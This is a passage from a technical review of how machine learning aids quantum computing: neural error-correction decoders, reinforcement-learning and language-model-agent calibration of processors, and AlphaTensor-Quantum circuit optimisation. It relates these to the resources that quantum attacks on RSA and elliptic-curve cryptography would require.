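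The difficulty is at the seams. A flag there may come from an error chain in one window or from an equivalent chain in the next. Either explanation is acceptable if both windows adopt it, but if both count the flip, or neither does, the total is wrong. The team therefore trained one network on first, middle and last windows together. They used simulated runs, in which the position of every error is known, to label each core. Real recordings reveal only the final outcome, so for fine-tuning they combined the windows' probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on into the probability P of an odd number of flips:

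P = ½ × [1 − (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂)(1 − 2p₃)…]

In simulated distance-7 runs with three windows, the network mislabeled 1.2% of first windows, 2.1% of middle ones and 1.1% of last ones. If these mistakes had been independent, the combined answer would have been wrong in 4.3% of runs, but it was wrong in only 0.38%. Most mistakes thus came in pairs that canceled, as they should if neighboring windows agree. The support for this is experimental. *Learning Neural Decoding with Parallelism and Self-Coordination for Quantum Error Correction* (2025), an earlier version of the work, offers only a conjecture, about matching rather than neural networks, that disagreements become exponentially rare with a long enough buffer.

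On the same type of accelerator that Google used for AlphaQubit 2, the parallel scheme took 0.98 microseconds per round at distance 25. This figure measures speed but not accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues trained the network only up to distance 7. Running windows in parallel also doesn't reduce the time needed to decode each one, because the network processes the 75 rounds in a distance-25 window in order. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AlphaQubit takes 170 microseconds per round at this distance. At that speed, one window would take nearly 13 milliseconds, over a thousand times the 10-microsecond reaction time in the estimate for elliptic curves.

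The team also tested accuracy on recordings from Zuchongzhi 3.2, a 107-qubit superconducting processor in China. The network had the lowest error rate at every distance. Its lead over belief matching, a slower but more accurate form of matching, was about 5% at distances 3 and 5. At distance 7 the lead was only 2%, which is roughly the measurement uncertainty.

### A modular decoder and a two-qubit operation

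Lange, Fjeldså and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Neural Decoder for Surface Code Memory and Logic on Superconducting Processors*, focused on making a network that can be adapted with few resources. Their basic module reads the flags in a distance-3 tile over two rounds and summarizes them in a vector. Four overlapping tiles cover a distance-5 code and nine cover distance 7. A small layer combines the vectors, and a recurrent layer tracks them over time. Because all tiles share the same parameters, the decoder grows only from 1.6 million parameters at distance 3 to 2.3 million at distance 7. The team trained each model on a single GPU.

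The table compares this decoder with AlphaQubit on Google's public Willow recordings, for one of the two types of stored state. It also includes the Zuchongzhi results. Λ here is calculated from the error rates at distances 3 and 7.

| Processor | Decoder | Distance 3 | Distance 5 | Distance 7 | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuchongzhi 3.2 | Plain matching | 1.828% | 1.480% | 1.278% | 1.20 |
| Zuchongzhi 3.2 | Correlated matching | 1.649% | 1.115% | 0.876% | 1.37 |
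| Zuchongzhi 3.2 | Belief matching | 1.531% | 1.023% | 0.802% | 1.38 |
| Zuchongzhi 3.2 | Window-parallel network | 1.451% | 0.971% | 0.783% | 1.36 |
| Willow | Plain matching | 1.35% | 0.849% | 0.562% | 1.55 |
| Willow | Modular network | 0.638% | 0.330% | 0.179% | 1.89 |
| Willow | AlphaQubit | 0.616% | 0.276% | 0.130% | 2.18 |

Both networks easily beat plain matching but do less well against better conventional decoders. On Zuchongzhi, the network's Λ is no higher than that of correlated or belief matching, so its lower error rates would save few if any qubits in a large code. On Willow, even the matching-based decoder Libra, with a Λ of 2.04, did better than the modular network.

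The modular network's error rate exceeds AlphaQubit's by 4% at distance 3 and 38% at distance 7. Lange and colleagues suspect that its memory is the cause, since it compresses the whole code into one vector per time step, whereas AlphaQubit keeps a vector for each check. Making the recurrent layer four times as wide closed about 40% of the gap at distance 7 but raised the number of parameters to 30 million. The table shows this wider version.

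The same design can decode logical operations, with only its combining layer and training label changed. On an IBM processor, Lange and colleagues merged two distance-3 patches by measuring extra checks along their shared boundary for three rounds. This procedure, called lattice surgery, measures whether two logical qubits have the same value without revealing either value, and it is a building block of surface-code computation. With the neural decoder, the merge result agreed with the final readings in 58.2% of test runs, compared with 56.2% for matching and 54.2% without correction. Random guessing would give 50%, so the processor was too noisy for a useful operation. The team did not measure decoding speed.

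### NVIDIA's open pre-decoders

NVIDIA, which supplies many of the GPUs used for decoding, has released a neural network that corrects only the easier errors. *Fast and accurate AI-based pre-decoders for surface codes* (Chamberland, Olle and colleagues, 2026) describes this pre-decoder. Its convolutional layers examine small neighborhoods in space and time, correct the errors they recognize and remove the flags those errors raised. A conventional matching program then corrects the remaining errors. Because the network works locally, the team can train it on a small code and use it on a much larger one.

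By NVIDIA's own measurements, adding the pre-decoder made plain matching 3.4 times faster and correlated matching 3.5 times faster at distance 31. The pre-decoder also reduced logical errors compared with plain matching. NVIDIA needed a larger network to get better accuracy than correlated matching, and even that network was more accurate only up to distance 13.

The speedups apply to a physical error rate of 0.6%, close to the threshold, where flags are dense and matching is slow. At the 0.1% assumed in the published attack designs, a pre-decoder has far fewer flags to remove and probably saves less time. *QuantiSpect* (2026), which describes a competing pre-decoder, reports a 3.11-fold speedup of the matching step at distance 23, not counting the time the network takes.

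*TCBP-JOBS* (Howe, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), another NVIDIA paper, reports that pre-decoding cut the color code's logical errors 347-fold at distance 31. The pipeline's conventional decoder, Chromobius, is fast but much less accurate than the color code allows. AlphaQubit 2 had already made about 500 times fewer errors than Chromobius at distance 15, so a weak baseline explains part of the gain.

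### Decoders for quantum LDPC codes

Matching works on the surface code because the software can treat each error as a line joining two flags. In a quantum LDPC code, one error can raise several flags, so it can't always be treated this way. The usual alternative is belief propagation, which repeatedly passes estimates between possible errors and parity checks until the estimates settle on an explanation. On quantum codes they often fail to settle, because several error patterns explain the flags equally well. A slower second stage, ordered statistics decoding (OSD), then ranks the possible errors and solves for a set consistent with the flags.

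The number of qubits these codes save depends largely on the decoder. The best-studied example, the gross code, stores 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits at distance 12 and uses 288 physical qubits in all. Howe and colleagues cite a comparison at a physical error rate of 0.1%. With Tesseract, the slow near-optimal decoder, the gross code protects as well as surface codes of distance 13 to 15 and needs 14 to 19 times fewer physical qubits. With belief propagation and OSD, it only matches a surface code of distance 11 and needs ten times fewer.

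*Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (Gu, Bonilla Ataides and colleagues at Harvard, 2026) describes Cascade, a convolutional network built to get Tesseract's accuracy at a usable speed. It applies one learned rule at every parity check, with different weights for neighbors in different directions. In simulations of the gross code at a physical error rate of 0.1%, Cascade reached about one logical error in 10¹⁰ rounds per logical qubit. That is about 4,000 times fewer errors than belief propagation with OSD and 17 times fewer than Relay, an improved form of belief propagation.

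Cascade also showed that code distance can understate how well a code performs. Gu and colleagues write the logical error rate P as a sum over the ways in which decoding can fail:

P ≈ Σ N(w) × p^w

Here p is the physical error rate and N(w) is the number of distinct combinations of w errors that defeat the decoder. The distance limits how small w can be, but not how many such combinations exist. In the gross code, small combinations are rare and larger ones are very numerous. At moderate p, the larger ones cause most failures, and P falls roughly as p¹¹. It flattens to about p^6.4, the slope that the distance predicts, only at very low p. Halving p cuts logical errors about 2,000-fold in the steep regime, compared with 84-fold on the flatter slope. Belief propagation with OSD fails on too many small combinations to reach the steep regime. Resource estimates based on distance alone may therefore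 overstate how many qubits are needed with an accurate decoder.

Cascade takes about 40 microseconds per round on a GPU, fast enough for atoms and ions but not for superconducting chips. Jin, Yelin and Gu (2026), in *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction*, redesigned it for FPGAs under the name Rapids. Each layer has its own circuit, so one layer can process a round while the layer before it starts on the next. The weights in the layers that mix features are 4-bit integers, which turns multiplication into a few shifts and additions. (To multiply by 5, the circuit shifts a number two binary places and adds the original.)

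Rapids needs two FPGAs for the gross code, takes 0.33 microseconds per round and returns its decision in 8 microseconds. It makes 16 times fewer logical errors than the real-time version of Relay. For a distance-19 surface code, one FPGA keeps up with a superconducting chip and returns a decision in 20 microseconds. Rapids makes nearly ten times fewer errors on this code than plain matching and 240 times fewer than union-find, a simpler decoder that can run in real time at that distance. All these error rates come from simulated noise.

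The surface-code circuit handles one position on the grid per clock cycle, and a round has (d + 1)² positions. It can keep pace up to distance 21 at 500 MHz, which Jin and colleagues give as the limit for large FPGA designs. Gidney's distance-25 qubits would need a wider circuit on more hardware. If each logical qubit had its own 250-watt FPGA, decoding 1,200 logical qubits would take 300 kilowatts. Jin and colleagues estimate that a custom chip would need only 10 watts.

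Even denser codes pack hundreds of logical qubits into one block. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and accurate neural triage decoding of ultra-high-rate quantum LDPC codes*, tested a network on one code with 148 logical qubits in 1,122 data qubits and another with 580 in 1,152. They prove that a decoder that judges each possible error separately can fail, even with exact probabilities. Two equally likely error patterns can produce the same flags, which gives every error in them a probability near one half, so the separate decisions may not combine into a valid correction. For these codes, the rate of such failures falls no faster than p⁴, however large the distance.

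Their decoder therefore checks whether its proposed correction explains all the flags, and runs the network again on any that remain. After four attempts, it tries altered versions of the problem. At a physical error rate of 1.5%, it made 4.7 times fewer logical errors than belief propagation with OSD on the first code, and 3.5 times fewer than a staged search decoder on the second. It was also 343 and 28 times faster than those decoders, respectively, but Hu and colleagues timed their network on a GPU and the conventional decoders on a CPU. Their noise model also leaves out how faulty gates spread errors between qubits.

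### Objections to neural decoders

Conventional decoders are ahead of neural ones on live machines. Google used one in its million-round run, and *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* describes a union-find decoder that Riverlane and Rigetti ran on an FPGA in under a microsecond, though with only eight qubits. For dense codes, *Hierarchical Decoding for Quantum Error Correction* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used belief propagation with OSD to decode a code with eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones, and fed corrections back during the run. The median decoding time was 67 microseconds, against a limit of two milliseconds on Quantinuum's Helios. Matching may also work on more codes than researchers assumed. *A matching decoder for bivariate bicycle codes* (Sahay, Williamson and Brown, 2026) adapts it to the gross code's family and reports competitive accuracy on some codes, although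 with simplified noise.

These examples show that small machines don't need neural networks. They provide little evidence about large superconducting codes, for which the fast conventional decoders lose accuracy. Most neural networks also take about the same time on every input, which helps because a single slow result from a search decoder can delay every operation that depends on it.

The compute needed for training is a more serious concern. Zhang and colleagues needed 50 GPU-hours at distance 3, 400 at distance 5 and 2,000 at distance 7. If that kept growing fivefold with each increase of two in distance, distance 25 would take about four billion GPU-hours. But decoders don't have to be trained this way. A single AlphaQubit 2 network was trained on many distances, and the modular decoder and NVIDIA's pre-decoder reuse local rules as the code grows. For LDPC codes, *Distilling Knowledge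 from Search* (2026) describes a single model trained on 15 different codes, under a noise model that assumes the checks are never faulty. Decoders still have to be fine-tuned repeatedly to each chip, because the noise changes over time.

The hardest objection to answer is that a neural network may fail on errors too rare to appear in tests. Matching provably corrects every combination of up to (d − 1)/2 errors in the surface code, but a neural network has no such guarantee. If it consistently decodes even one small combination incorrectly, its logical error rate will stop falling as the hardware improves. Gu and colleagues saw no such floor down to 2 × 10⁻¹¹, but an attack on RSA needs a rate nearer 10⁻¹⁵. Testing at that rate directly is impractical, because a machine running one round per microsecond would take about 32 years to reach its first expected failure.

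Ordinary tests at higher error rates missed a weakness in NVIDIA's TCBP-JOBS decoder that appears at lower ones. The decoder uses a small neural network to improve the probabilities from belief propagation, then searches for a correction on a GPU. At physical error rates of 0.1% to 0.4%, Howe and colleagues found it about as accurate as Tesseract and up to 13,000 times faster. They then estimated logical error rates down to 10⁻¹², using a statistical method that steers simulations toward rare failures. At physical error rates of 0.05% and below, TCBP-JOBS was less accurate than Tesseract and failed on some combinations of four faults that Tesseract corrected.

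*Fooling the Decoder* (2025) searches for error patterns that mislead a learned decoder and finds them, though it notes that the network's small size may be the cause.

Conventional decoders for dense codes have the same weakness, because the guarantee applies only to matching decoders. *Low-weight quantum syndrome errors in belief propagation decoding* (2026) examines four-error combinations that belief propagation handles badly in the gross code. Adding those combinations to the decoder's tables removed the failures. Hu and colleagues do something similar in training, storing the cases their network gets wrong and replaying them until it corrects them repeatedly. Both remedies depend on finding the bad cases first, so targeted searches like those Howe and colleagues ran seem essential before anyone relies on a learned decoder for a long computation.

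### Which codes need a learned decoder

For the surface code, learned decoders help but don't look necessary. In Gu and colleagues' simulations at a physical error rate of 0.2%, Cascade had a Λ of 8.4, compared with 7.8 for correlated matching and 5.0 for plain matching. By the rough 1/(ln Λ)² rule, Cascade would need about 7% fewer qubits than correlated matching. The gain is larger if union-find is the only alternative that is fast enough. Jin and colleagues calculate that union-find would need distance 31 to match Rapids at distance 19, or 1,921 physical qubits per logical qubit instead of 721.

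The case is stronger for color codes on superconducting chips, where so far only neural networks have come close to being both fast and accurate at larger code distances.

The gross code falls in between, because Relay already has a real-time version. Rapids' 16-fold advantage over Relay is equivalent to lowering the physical error rate by about 22% on the steep p¹¹ slope, or by about 35% on the p^6.4 slope. The gain is considerable, but hardware improvements could also provide it. Atom and ion machines leave enough time for slower decoders to run. TCBP-JOBS takes about 4 milliseconds for 12 rounds of the gross code, and its learned component is small.

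Learned decoding seems closest to being necessary for codes with hundreds of logical qubits per block. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the conventional decoders took 44 to 163 milliseconds per round, while neutral-atom machines complete a round in about one millisecond. When the network processed 64 runs at a time, it averaged 0.5 milliseconds on the first code and 1.5 on the second. A conventional decoder rewritten for GPUs might close part of that gap, but nobody has shown one that is fast enough at this accuracy.

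## AI that tunes and calibrates quantum processors

Calibration, the setting of the control signals that operate the qubits, affects how many errors decoders have to deal with. Google now uses a reinforcement-learning program to adjust a chip's settings based on data from error correction. Other groups use language models to run the experiments that get a new processor working.

### Thousands of settings that drift

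On a superconducting chip, every gate is a shaped electrical pulse. *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (Sivak, Morvan and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings that shape these pulses on Google's Willow chips. A single-qubit gate has five, including the amplitude and frequency of its microwave pulse. A two-qubit gate has seven, which control the coupling between the qubits, shifts in their frequencies and small phase corrections. Another eight per qubit compensate for distortions in the wiring. In the distance-7 surface code, the reinforcement learning program adjusted 2,657 settings.

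Physicists normally find these values with dedicated experiments on a few settings at a time. To find a qubit's frequency, they send pulses at many frequencies and see which one excites it. They then vary the pulse's amplitude to find the one that takes the qubit exactly from 0 to 1. Google has automated this sequence for chips of about a hundred qubits, but its experts still spent days on cases the software could not handle reliably.

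The best values then drift because defects in the chip's materials change and the control instruments warm up or cool down. According to PostQuantum's *Reinforcement Learning Quantum Error Correction* (2026), an analysis by the consultant Marin Ivezic, operators typically retune pulse amplitudes and frequencies every one to six hours and two-qubit gates about twice a day. They also fully recalibrate a 100-qubit machine about once a day, which takes an hour or more.

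Conventional recalibration ends the computation, because the calibration experiments would destroy the logical state. The longer a single run lasts, the more this hinders an attack. Gidney's RSA design needs about nine runs of 12 hours each, so operators could recalibrate between runs but would have to go at least twice the usual interval without adjusting the pulses. The 18-minute attack on an elliptic curve would fit between two recalibrations, although a machine with 5,000 times as many qubits has far more settings that can go wrong in that time. The neutral-atom designs would have to run for 10 to about 900 days.

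Some methods recalibrate the processor without stopping the computation. The machine can move the logical qubit away from a drifted area of the chip, retune that area and move the qubit back, but this takes extra qubits and time. In 2016 a Google team instead fed error-detection data directly back to the controls, using hand-made rules that were difficult to scale up.

### Detection events as the learning signal

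The newer Google method also uses data that error correction already produces. A badly set pulse causes errors, and errors trigger detection events, the signals that a decoder works from. If a small adjustment to the pulses makes detection events rarer, it has probably reduced the errors.

For each setting, the program stores a best guess and a spread, which determines how far from that guess it will experiment. It then works in cycles called epochs:

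1. The program draws about 40 complete sets of settings at random around its best guesses, so that every setting changes slightly at once.
2. The chip stores a logical qubit for 25 rounds, 4,000 times over, with each set. That gives 100,000 rounds of data per set.
3. The program counts how often each parity check produced a detection event.
4. It moves its best guesses a small step toward the sets with fewer detection events, and adjusts the spreads.

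This is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a reward, here a low detection rate. A term in the algorithm stops the spreads from shrinking to zero, so the program keeps trying new values and can follow the best ones as they drift.

Changing more than a thousand settings at once makes it hard to tell which change helped. The program therefore evaluates each setting using only the parity checks that the setting can affect. This is possible because each check depends only on the gates near it in space and time. In the distance-5 surface code, a check depended on 302 of the 1,582 settings on average, and each setting affected about 18 checks.

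The logical error rate would be a more direct measure, but it has three drawbacks. It can't be measured during a real computation, because nobody knows the correct logical state to compare the result with. Logical errors also become exponentially rarer as the code grows, so measuring their rate takes exponentially more rounds. And a single number for the whole code doesn't show which of the thousands of settings is at fault.

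The detection rate C can stand in for it because C is roughly proportional to the physical error rate, which the surface code's scaling relation links to the logical error rate ε. For small changes, this gives:

Δε / ε ≈ (d+1)/2 × ΔC / C

At distance 7, cutting detection events by 1% should therefore cut logical errors by about 4%. The team checked this relation on Willow by shifting the settings in random directions, and it held well for small changes. They also measured the logical error rate separately, because poor settings could reduce detection events by making the checks less sensitive without removing errors.

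Sivak had used a simpler version of the idea at Yale. In *Real-time quantum error correction beyond break-even* (2022), published in *Nature* in 2023, he and his colleagues stored a logical qubit in a microwave resonator and used reinforcement learning to tune the error-correction circuit on the device itself. The corrected qubit lasted 2.27 times as long as the best uncorrected one in the same device. A ratio of 1 is break-even, the point at which error correction stops doing more harm than good. The code was small enough for the team to optimize the logical qubit's performance directly. Using the detection rate instead makes a similar approach workable on larger codes.

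Google's program is simple by the standards of current AI. It uses only a mean and a variance for each setting, instead of a neural network, because the chip supplies data too slowly to train anything more complex. PostQuantum describes it as closer to adaptive optimization than to the game-playing systems that made reinforcement learning famous.

### Results on Willow and in simulation

The table separates the tests on Willow processors from those in simulation.

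| Test | Code and distance | Settings | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning after expert calibration | Surface, 5 | 1,582 | Willow | About 20% fewer logical errors |
| Fine-tuning after expert calibration | Color, 5 | 1,489 | Willow | About 20% fewer logical errors |
| Fine-tuning after expert calibration | Surface, 7 | 2,657 | Willow | 0.077% logical errors per round, a record |
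| Recovery from scrambled settings | Surface, 5 | 1,582 | Willow | Expert level after about 1,000 epochs |
| Deliberately added drift | Surface, 5 | 924 | Willow | 24% fewer logical errors, 2.4 times as stable |
| Adjustment during one long run | Surface, 3 | 41 | Simulation | Better than fixed settings if drift is slow |
| Scaling | Surface, up to 15 | 38,670 | Simulation | Learning speed independent of code size |

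The 20% gain is the best-supported result. Google's team repeated the fine-tuning five times for each distance-5 code, always starting from a chip that its experts had already tuned. The improvement took about 200 epochs, or 3 to 33 hours at one to ten minutes per epoch on the present equipment.

The record error rate at distance 7 is just over half the 0.143% that Google reported for Willow in 2024, but tuning explains only part of the difference. With the same matching decoder on both sets of data, the rate fell from 0.227% to 0.142%. If fine-tuning removed a fifth of the errors here too, a better chip and better conventional calibration lowered the rate from 0.227% to about 0.178%, and fine-tuning lowered it from there to 0.142%. Replacing the matching decoder with AlphaQubit 2 then lowered it to 0.077%, a larger reduction than the tuning provided.

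PostQuantum estimates that 20% fewer logical errors at distance 7 corresponds to a 5% to 7% increase in Λ. By the rough 1/(ln Λ)² rule, this would reduce the physical qubits needed per logical qubit by 12% to 16% at Willow's 2024 Λ of 2.14, and by 4% to 6% at a Λ of 10. The gain from fine-tuning is therefore about as large as AlphaQubit's advantage over the best matching decoder. The effect on errors grows with distance, and at distance 25 the same improvement in the physical qubits would roughly halve the logical error rate. Sivak, Morvan and colleagues did not report a new Λ because they had tuned the chip only for the distance-7 code, and comparing it with smaller codes might have overstated Λ.

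Google also used the method in an experiment on magic-state cultivation, a way of preparing magic states, where it reduced the error rate by about a factor of ten. If gains of that size persist in larger machines, they could matter more than the 20% gain in storage, because an attack uses so many magic states.

To test the response to drift, the team deliberately shifted several settings, some in a sudden step and others in slow waves. Performance degraded when the settings were fixed. With continuous adjustment, the detection rate stayed below its starting level, except briefly when the drift was too fast, and the standard deviation of the logical error rate was 2.4 times smaller.

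The 3.5-fold gain in stability reported in the paper's abstract includes the effect of retuning the decoder. The team retuned it afterwards on saved data, using estimates of the logical error rate, so this part of the method would not work during a computation in its current form. Against natural drift, the program reduced the power of slow fluctuations by about 4 decibels, which makes their typical size 1.6 times smaller.

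### Tuning during a computation that cannot restart

In all the hardware tests, the logical qubit was restarted about every 25 rounds, and the reported gains are for the program's best guesses at the settings. A long computation has only one logical state, which would be exposed to all the settings the program tries, most of them slightly worse than its best guess. The program can learn only by trying such settings, so learning adds errors.

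Sivak, Morvan and colleagues tested in simulation whether the benefit outweighs the extra errors. They simulated 1.8 billion rounds of a distance-3 surface code, equivalent to half an hour on a superconducting chip, with settings that drifted in a regular wave. When the program experimented too widely, the extra errors canceled the benefit, and when it experimented too little, it fell behind the drift. With a moderate amount of experimentation, it came close to the best possible performance, provided that one full wave of drift took longer than about 150 epochs.

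On Willow, the program needed about 130 epochs to recover from a sudden shift. At one to ten minutes per epoch, recovery takes 2 to 22 hours, which is too slow for a 12-hour run. Most of this time is overhead, because the rounds in an epoch take only 4 seconds on the chip. A program that learned directly from a running computation could therefore respond in about nine minutes. That would be fast enough to follow slow drift through an RSA run, but an elliptic-curve attack would be half over before the program first responded. *Towards a quantum computer that learns from its errors* (Sivak and Klimov, 2026) lists faster communication between the program and the processor as one of the main improvements still needed.

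On a neutral-atom machine, with rounds of about a millisecond and the same amount of data, one epoch would take over an hour and a full response about six days. The method should work in principle on any type of qubit, according to the paper describing it, but a neutral-atom machine would need hardware that drifts very slowly or a program that learns from much less data.

Some disturbances are too fast for the program to correct, even on a superconducting chip. High-energy particles can disrupt many qubits at once, and the effect fades long before the program could respond. PostQuantum also cites work at the Niels Bohr Institute in which a qubit's lifetime jumped between two values within tens of milliseconds. Only better hardware or an error-correcting code with enough margin can deal with such events.

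The evidence that the method scales comes from simulations of surface codes up to distance 15. Larger codes did not take more epochs to tune, because each parity check still depended only on nearby gates. If this holds on real chips, it would matter greatly for the half-million-qubit machine for breaking elliptic curves, which would have nearly 14 million settings at the distance-7 experiment's 27 per qubit. But the simulation assumed that each gate's error rate depends only on that gate's own settings. It left out cross-talk and correlated drift, which could link distant settings and weaken the program's main advantage.

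### Language models that run calibration experiments

Reinforcement learning from detection events needs a chip that can already run error correction. Even for the test with scrambled settings, Google's team first calibrated the chip by conventional means. Bring-up, the job of finding the qubits on a new chip and getting them to respond, involves choosing experiments, reading plots and working out why a measurement failed. Language-model agents, which plan steps and operate software, are meant for this work.

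An early example is the "k-agents" system described in *Agents for self-driving laboratories applied to quantum computing* (2024). Some of its agents hold descriptions of laboratory operations and methods for analyzing results. Others break a procedure into steps, run each one and choose the next based on the outcome. The agents calibrated and operated a superconducting processor for hours without human help. They also produced entangled states, in which the qubits' measurement results are linked, and matched the quality human scientists achieved. The system in *Large Language Model-Assisted Superconducting Qubit Experiments* (2026) relies less on prepared tools because its language model writes new ones as needed. The system characterized a resonator and ran an experiment on measuring a qubit without disturbing its state.

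The largest test reported so far, in *Vibe Calibration* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), used a 112-qubit chip in Beijing. The AI agent follows procedures written as decision trees, and each procedure includes a numerical test that a result must pass before the agent saves it. For example, if a later measurement suggests that the agent has settled on the wrong frequency, it returns to the frequency search. The agent uses a fine-tuned version of Qwen, an open language model, and runs in Anthropic's Claude Code software.

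Experts first supervised every step on a one-qubit device while a language model turned the successful sequences into reusable instructions. On a 16-qubit chip, the agent then worked alone but called an expert when it met an unfamiliar error, and the team added each solution to the instructions. It ran without human intervention only on the 112-qubit chip, where it calibrated 108 qubits in 4.7 hours, four to five times faster than experts calibrated all 112. On a subset of 16 qubits, its results agreed with the experts' on 14.

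The agent's calibration was not quite as good as the experts'. Its qubits kept their energy just as long, a median of about 96 microseconds, but they kept their phase for a measured median of only 7.9 microseconds, compared with 14.4 for the experts'. Xu and colleagues explain that the experts set each qubit to the point where it is least sensitive to magnetic noise, while the agent stopped near that point. Part of the speedup therefore comes from skipping this fine-tuning. The agent's procedures also cover only single qubits and their readout, not the two-qubit gates that every parity check depends on.

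Still, such automation will be necessary for large machines. At their respective rates, a single agent would need about 2.4 years to calibrate half a million qubits, and one team of experts would need 10 to 12 years. Many copies of an agent can work on different parts of a machine in parallel if the control electronics allow it, while training thousands of calibration specialists is much harder.

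OpenAI tested a general-purpose model on a smaller chip. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 Sol helps run quantum computing experiments* describes how the MIT graduate student Beatriz Yankelevich connected the model to her laboratory's software. The Quantum Insider's *OpenAI Says AI Agents May Make Great Quantum Lab Assistants* reports that the model characterized a six-qubit chip, choosing the measurement settings, running the hardware and using each result to decide the next step. The model worked well when signals were clear but sometimes needed an expert when they were weak, noisy or physically ambiguous. OpenAI says such agents could save days of hands-on work.

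### Models that read calibration plots

NVIDIA's Ising Calibration also targets weak and ambiguous signals. It is a vision-language model, which means it takes images as well as text. Given the plot from a calibration experiment, it assesses whether the experiment worked and how good the fit is, and extracts the fitted values. An agent can then use this output to choose the next adjustment.

*QCalEval* (2026), which introduced the first version, tests models on 243 samples from 22 families of experiments. Without worked examples, NVIDIA's model scored 74.7 and the best general-purpose model 72.3, so the specialized training gave only a small lead. The training was less helpful for learning from examples supplied with the question. Frontier closed models improved substantially with such examples, while many open models got worse.

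In July 2026 NVIDIA released version 1.5, which has 31 billion parameters. NVIDIA reports that it does 87% better than the first version when given related examples. If the maximum score is 100, the first version scored at most about 54 in that setting, which means much of the gain comes from making up for the first version's weakness.

Quartz (2026) repeats NVIDIA's claim that the model cuts calibration from days to hours. NVIDIA's announcement of version 1.5 describes fully automated calibration, but NVIDIA's model card (2026) says experts should validate the outputs before anyone acts on them. Other companies have built on the model. Quantum Computing Report describes how Q-CTRL's software tuned a 21-qubit processor from a cold start, and IQM (2026) announced agents that inspect many qubits at once. Both accounts rest on the companies' own claims, and IQM's announcement gives no success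 rate.

### Keeping a neutral-atom machine's laser on frequency

Neutral-atom computers depend on lasers that hold an exact frequency. QuEra's *AI Laser Locking for Quantum Computers* explains that a disturbance can shift a laser to a neighboring frequency, where it looks stable but no longer controls the atoms. To recover, the controller has to sweep a coarse adjustment past the right point, ease back to lock onto the correct frequency and check it against an absolute reference. QuEra had already automated recovery from common disturbances, but rarer, more severe ones needed an expert.

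In 2026 QuEra gave Anthropic's Claude control of a laser on a test bench, within safety limits set by its engineers. The researchers created faults, and Claude changed the laser's settings and observed the results, sometimes alone overnight. The engineers then turned the strategies it found into an ordinary control program that handles faults without a language model. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ научился настраивать квантовый компьютер, и делает это гораздо быстрее человека* (2026), reports that this program recovered the laser in 695 of 700 trials. Most recoveries took less than six seconds and the hardest took 10 to 14, compared with five to ten minutes for a specialist.

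Claude also reduced the laser's remaining noise fivefold, to a level comparable with an expert's tuning. In one night, it found the settings for a second laser at a different wavelength, a job that can take weeks. The tests covered only one subsystem, away from a working quantum computer.

Faster recovery makes a machine available more of the time, but a laser failure could still ruin a long attack. A six-second recovery lasts about 6,000 rounds of error correction on a neutral-atom machine. If the parity checks need the failed laser, the logical state would probably be lost before the laser recovered. For runs of many days, the lower noise may be more valuable than the faster recovery, because QuEra's tuned laser stopped losing its lock during unattended operation.

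### What tuning cannot do

Calibration removes errors caused by wrong settings. Sivak and Klimov distinguish these from errors caused by a qubit's contact with its surroundings, which no setting can completely prevent. In their team's scaling simulations, the logical error rate fell as the program learned, then leveled off at a minimum set by the second kind of error. Tuning also cannot add qubits to the chip or repair those that were defective when fabricated.

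Once experts have tuned a chip, further tuning seems to offer little improvement. A 20% cut in logical errors at distance 7 requires only about a 5% cut in physical errors. The superconducting attack designs need two-qubit gate errors about 60% below those of the 72-qubit Willow chip. Most of this reduction has to come from better materials, chip design and fabrication.

PostQuantum concludes that Google's result weakens a long-standing objection to attacks that run for days, but does not by itself bring forward the date of a code-breaking machine. The next test is to adjust the settings during a single logical computation on real hardware, which nobody has yet reported doing.

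## AlphaTensor-Quantum and the search for cheaper circuits

AI can help get more out of quantum hardware through better decoding and calibration, and it can also help find circuits that need fewer resources to run. AlphaTensor-Quantum, a program from Google DeepMind and the quantum computing company Quantinuum, searches for such circuits by playing a mathematical game. In 2026, more than a hundred people and their AI agents took part in a public contest to reduce the resources needed for the main step in an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography.

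### Why T and Toffoli gates set the cost

Error-corrected machines run two kinds of gates, Clifford and non-Clifford. Clifford gates, such as the CNOT, which flips one qubit if another is 1, take few resources. But an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates, so an attack also needs a non-Clifford gate, usually the T gate. The T gate rotates the phase of a qubit's 1 component by 45 degrees, and each use consumes a magic state. Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* that a T gate takes about a hundred times the resources of a CNOT between neighboring qubits. A Toffoli gate takes seven T gates if built directly. With extra qubits, measurements and the best magic-state factories, it takes only the resources of two T gates.

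Halving the number of Toffoli gates would cut the 18-minute attack on an elliptic curve to 9 minutes. Designers could instead keep the run time and build fewer factories. In Gidney's RSA design, the work area that contains the factories takes up 19% of the physical qubits. Fewer gates also leave fewer chances for a logical error, which allows a smaller code distance, but this saves few qubits. At a Λ of 10, a tenfold cut in gates would reduce the code distance by one step, for example from 25 to 23, and save 15% of the physical qubits.

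### From a circuit to a table of zeros and ones

AlphaTensor-Quantum works on a table that describes the expensive part of a circuit:

1. Software separates the Clifford gates from a core that contains only CNOT and T gates. Hadamard gates, which create superpositions, do not fit into this core, so the software replaces them with extra qubits and measurements.
2. Each T gate in the core acts on the parity of some group of qubits, meaning whether an odd number of them are 1. The software records the group as a list u with one entry per qubit. In a four-qubit circuit, a T gate on the parity of the first and third qubits becomes (1, 0, 1, 0).
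3. Each list generates a three-dimensional table whose entry at position (i, j, k) is uᵢ × uⱼ × uₖ. The software adds up the tables for all the T gates and keeps only whether each total is odd or even. The result is the circuit's signature tensor.

Two cores with the same signature tensor perform the same computation, apart from Clifford gates. Each list requires one T gate, so the task is to find the fewest lists whose tables add up to the given tensor.

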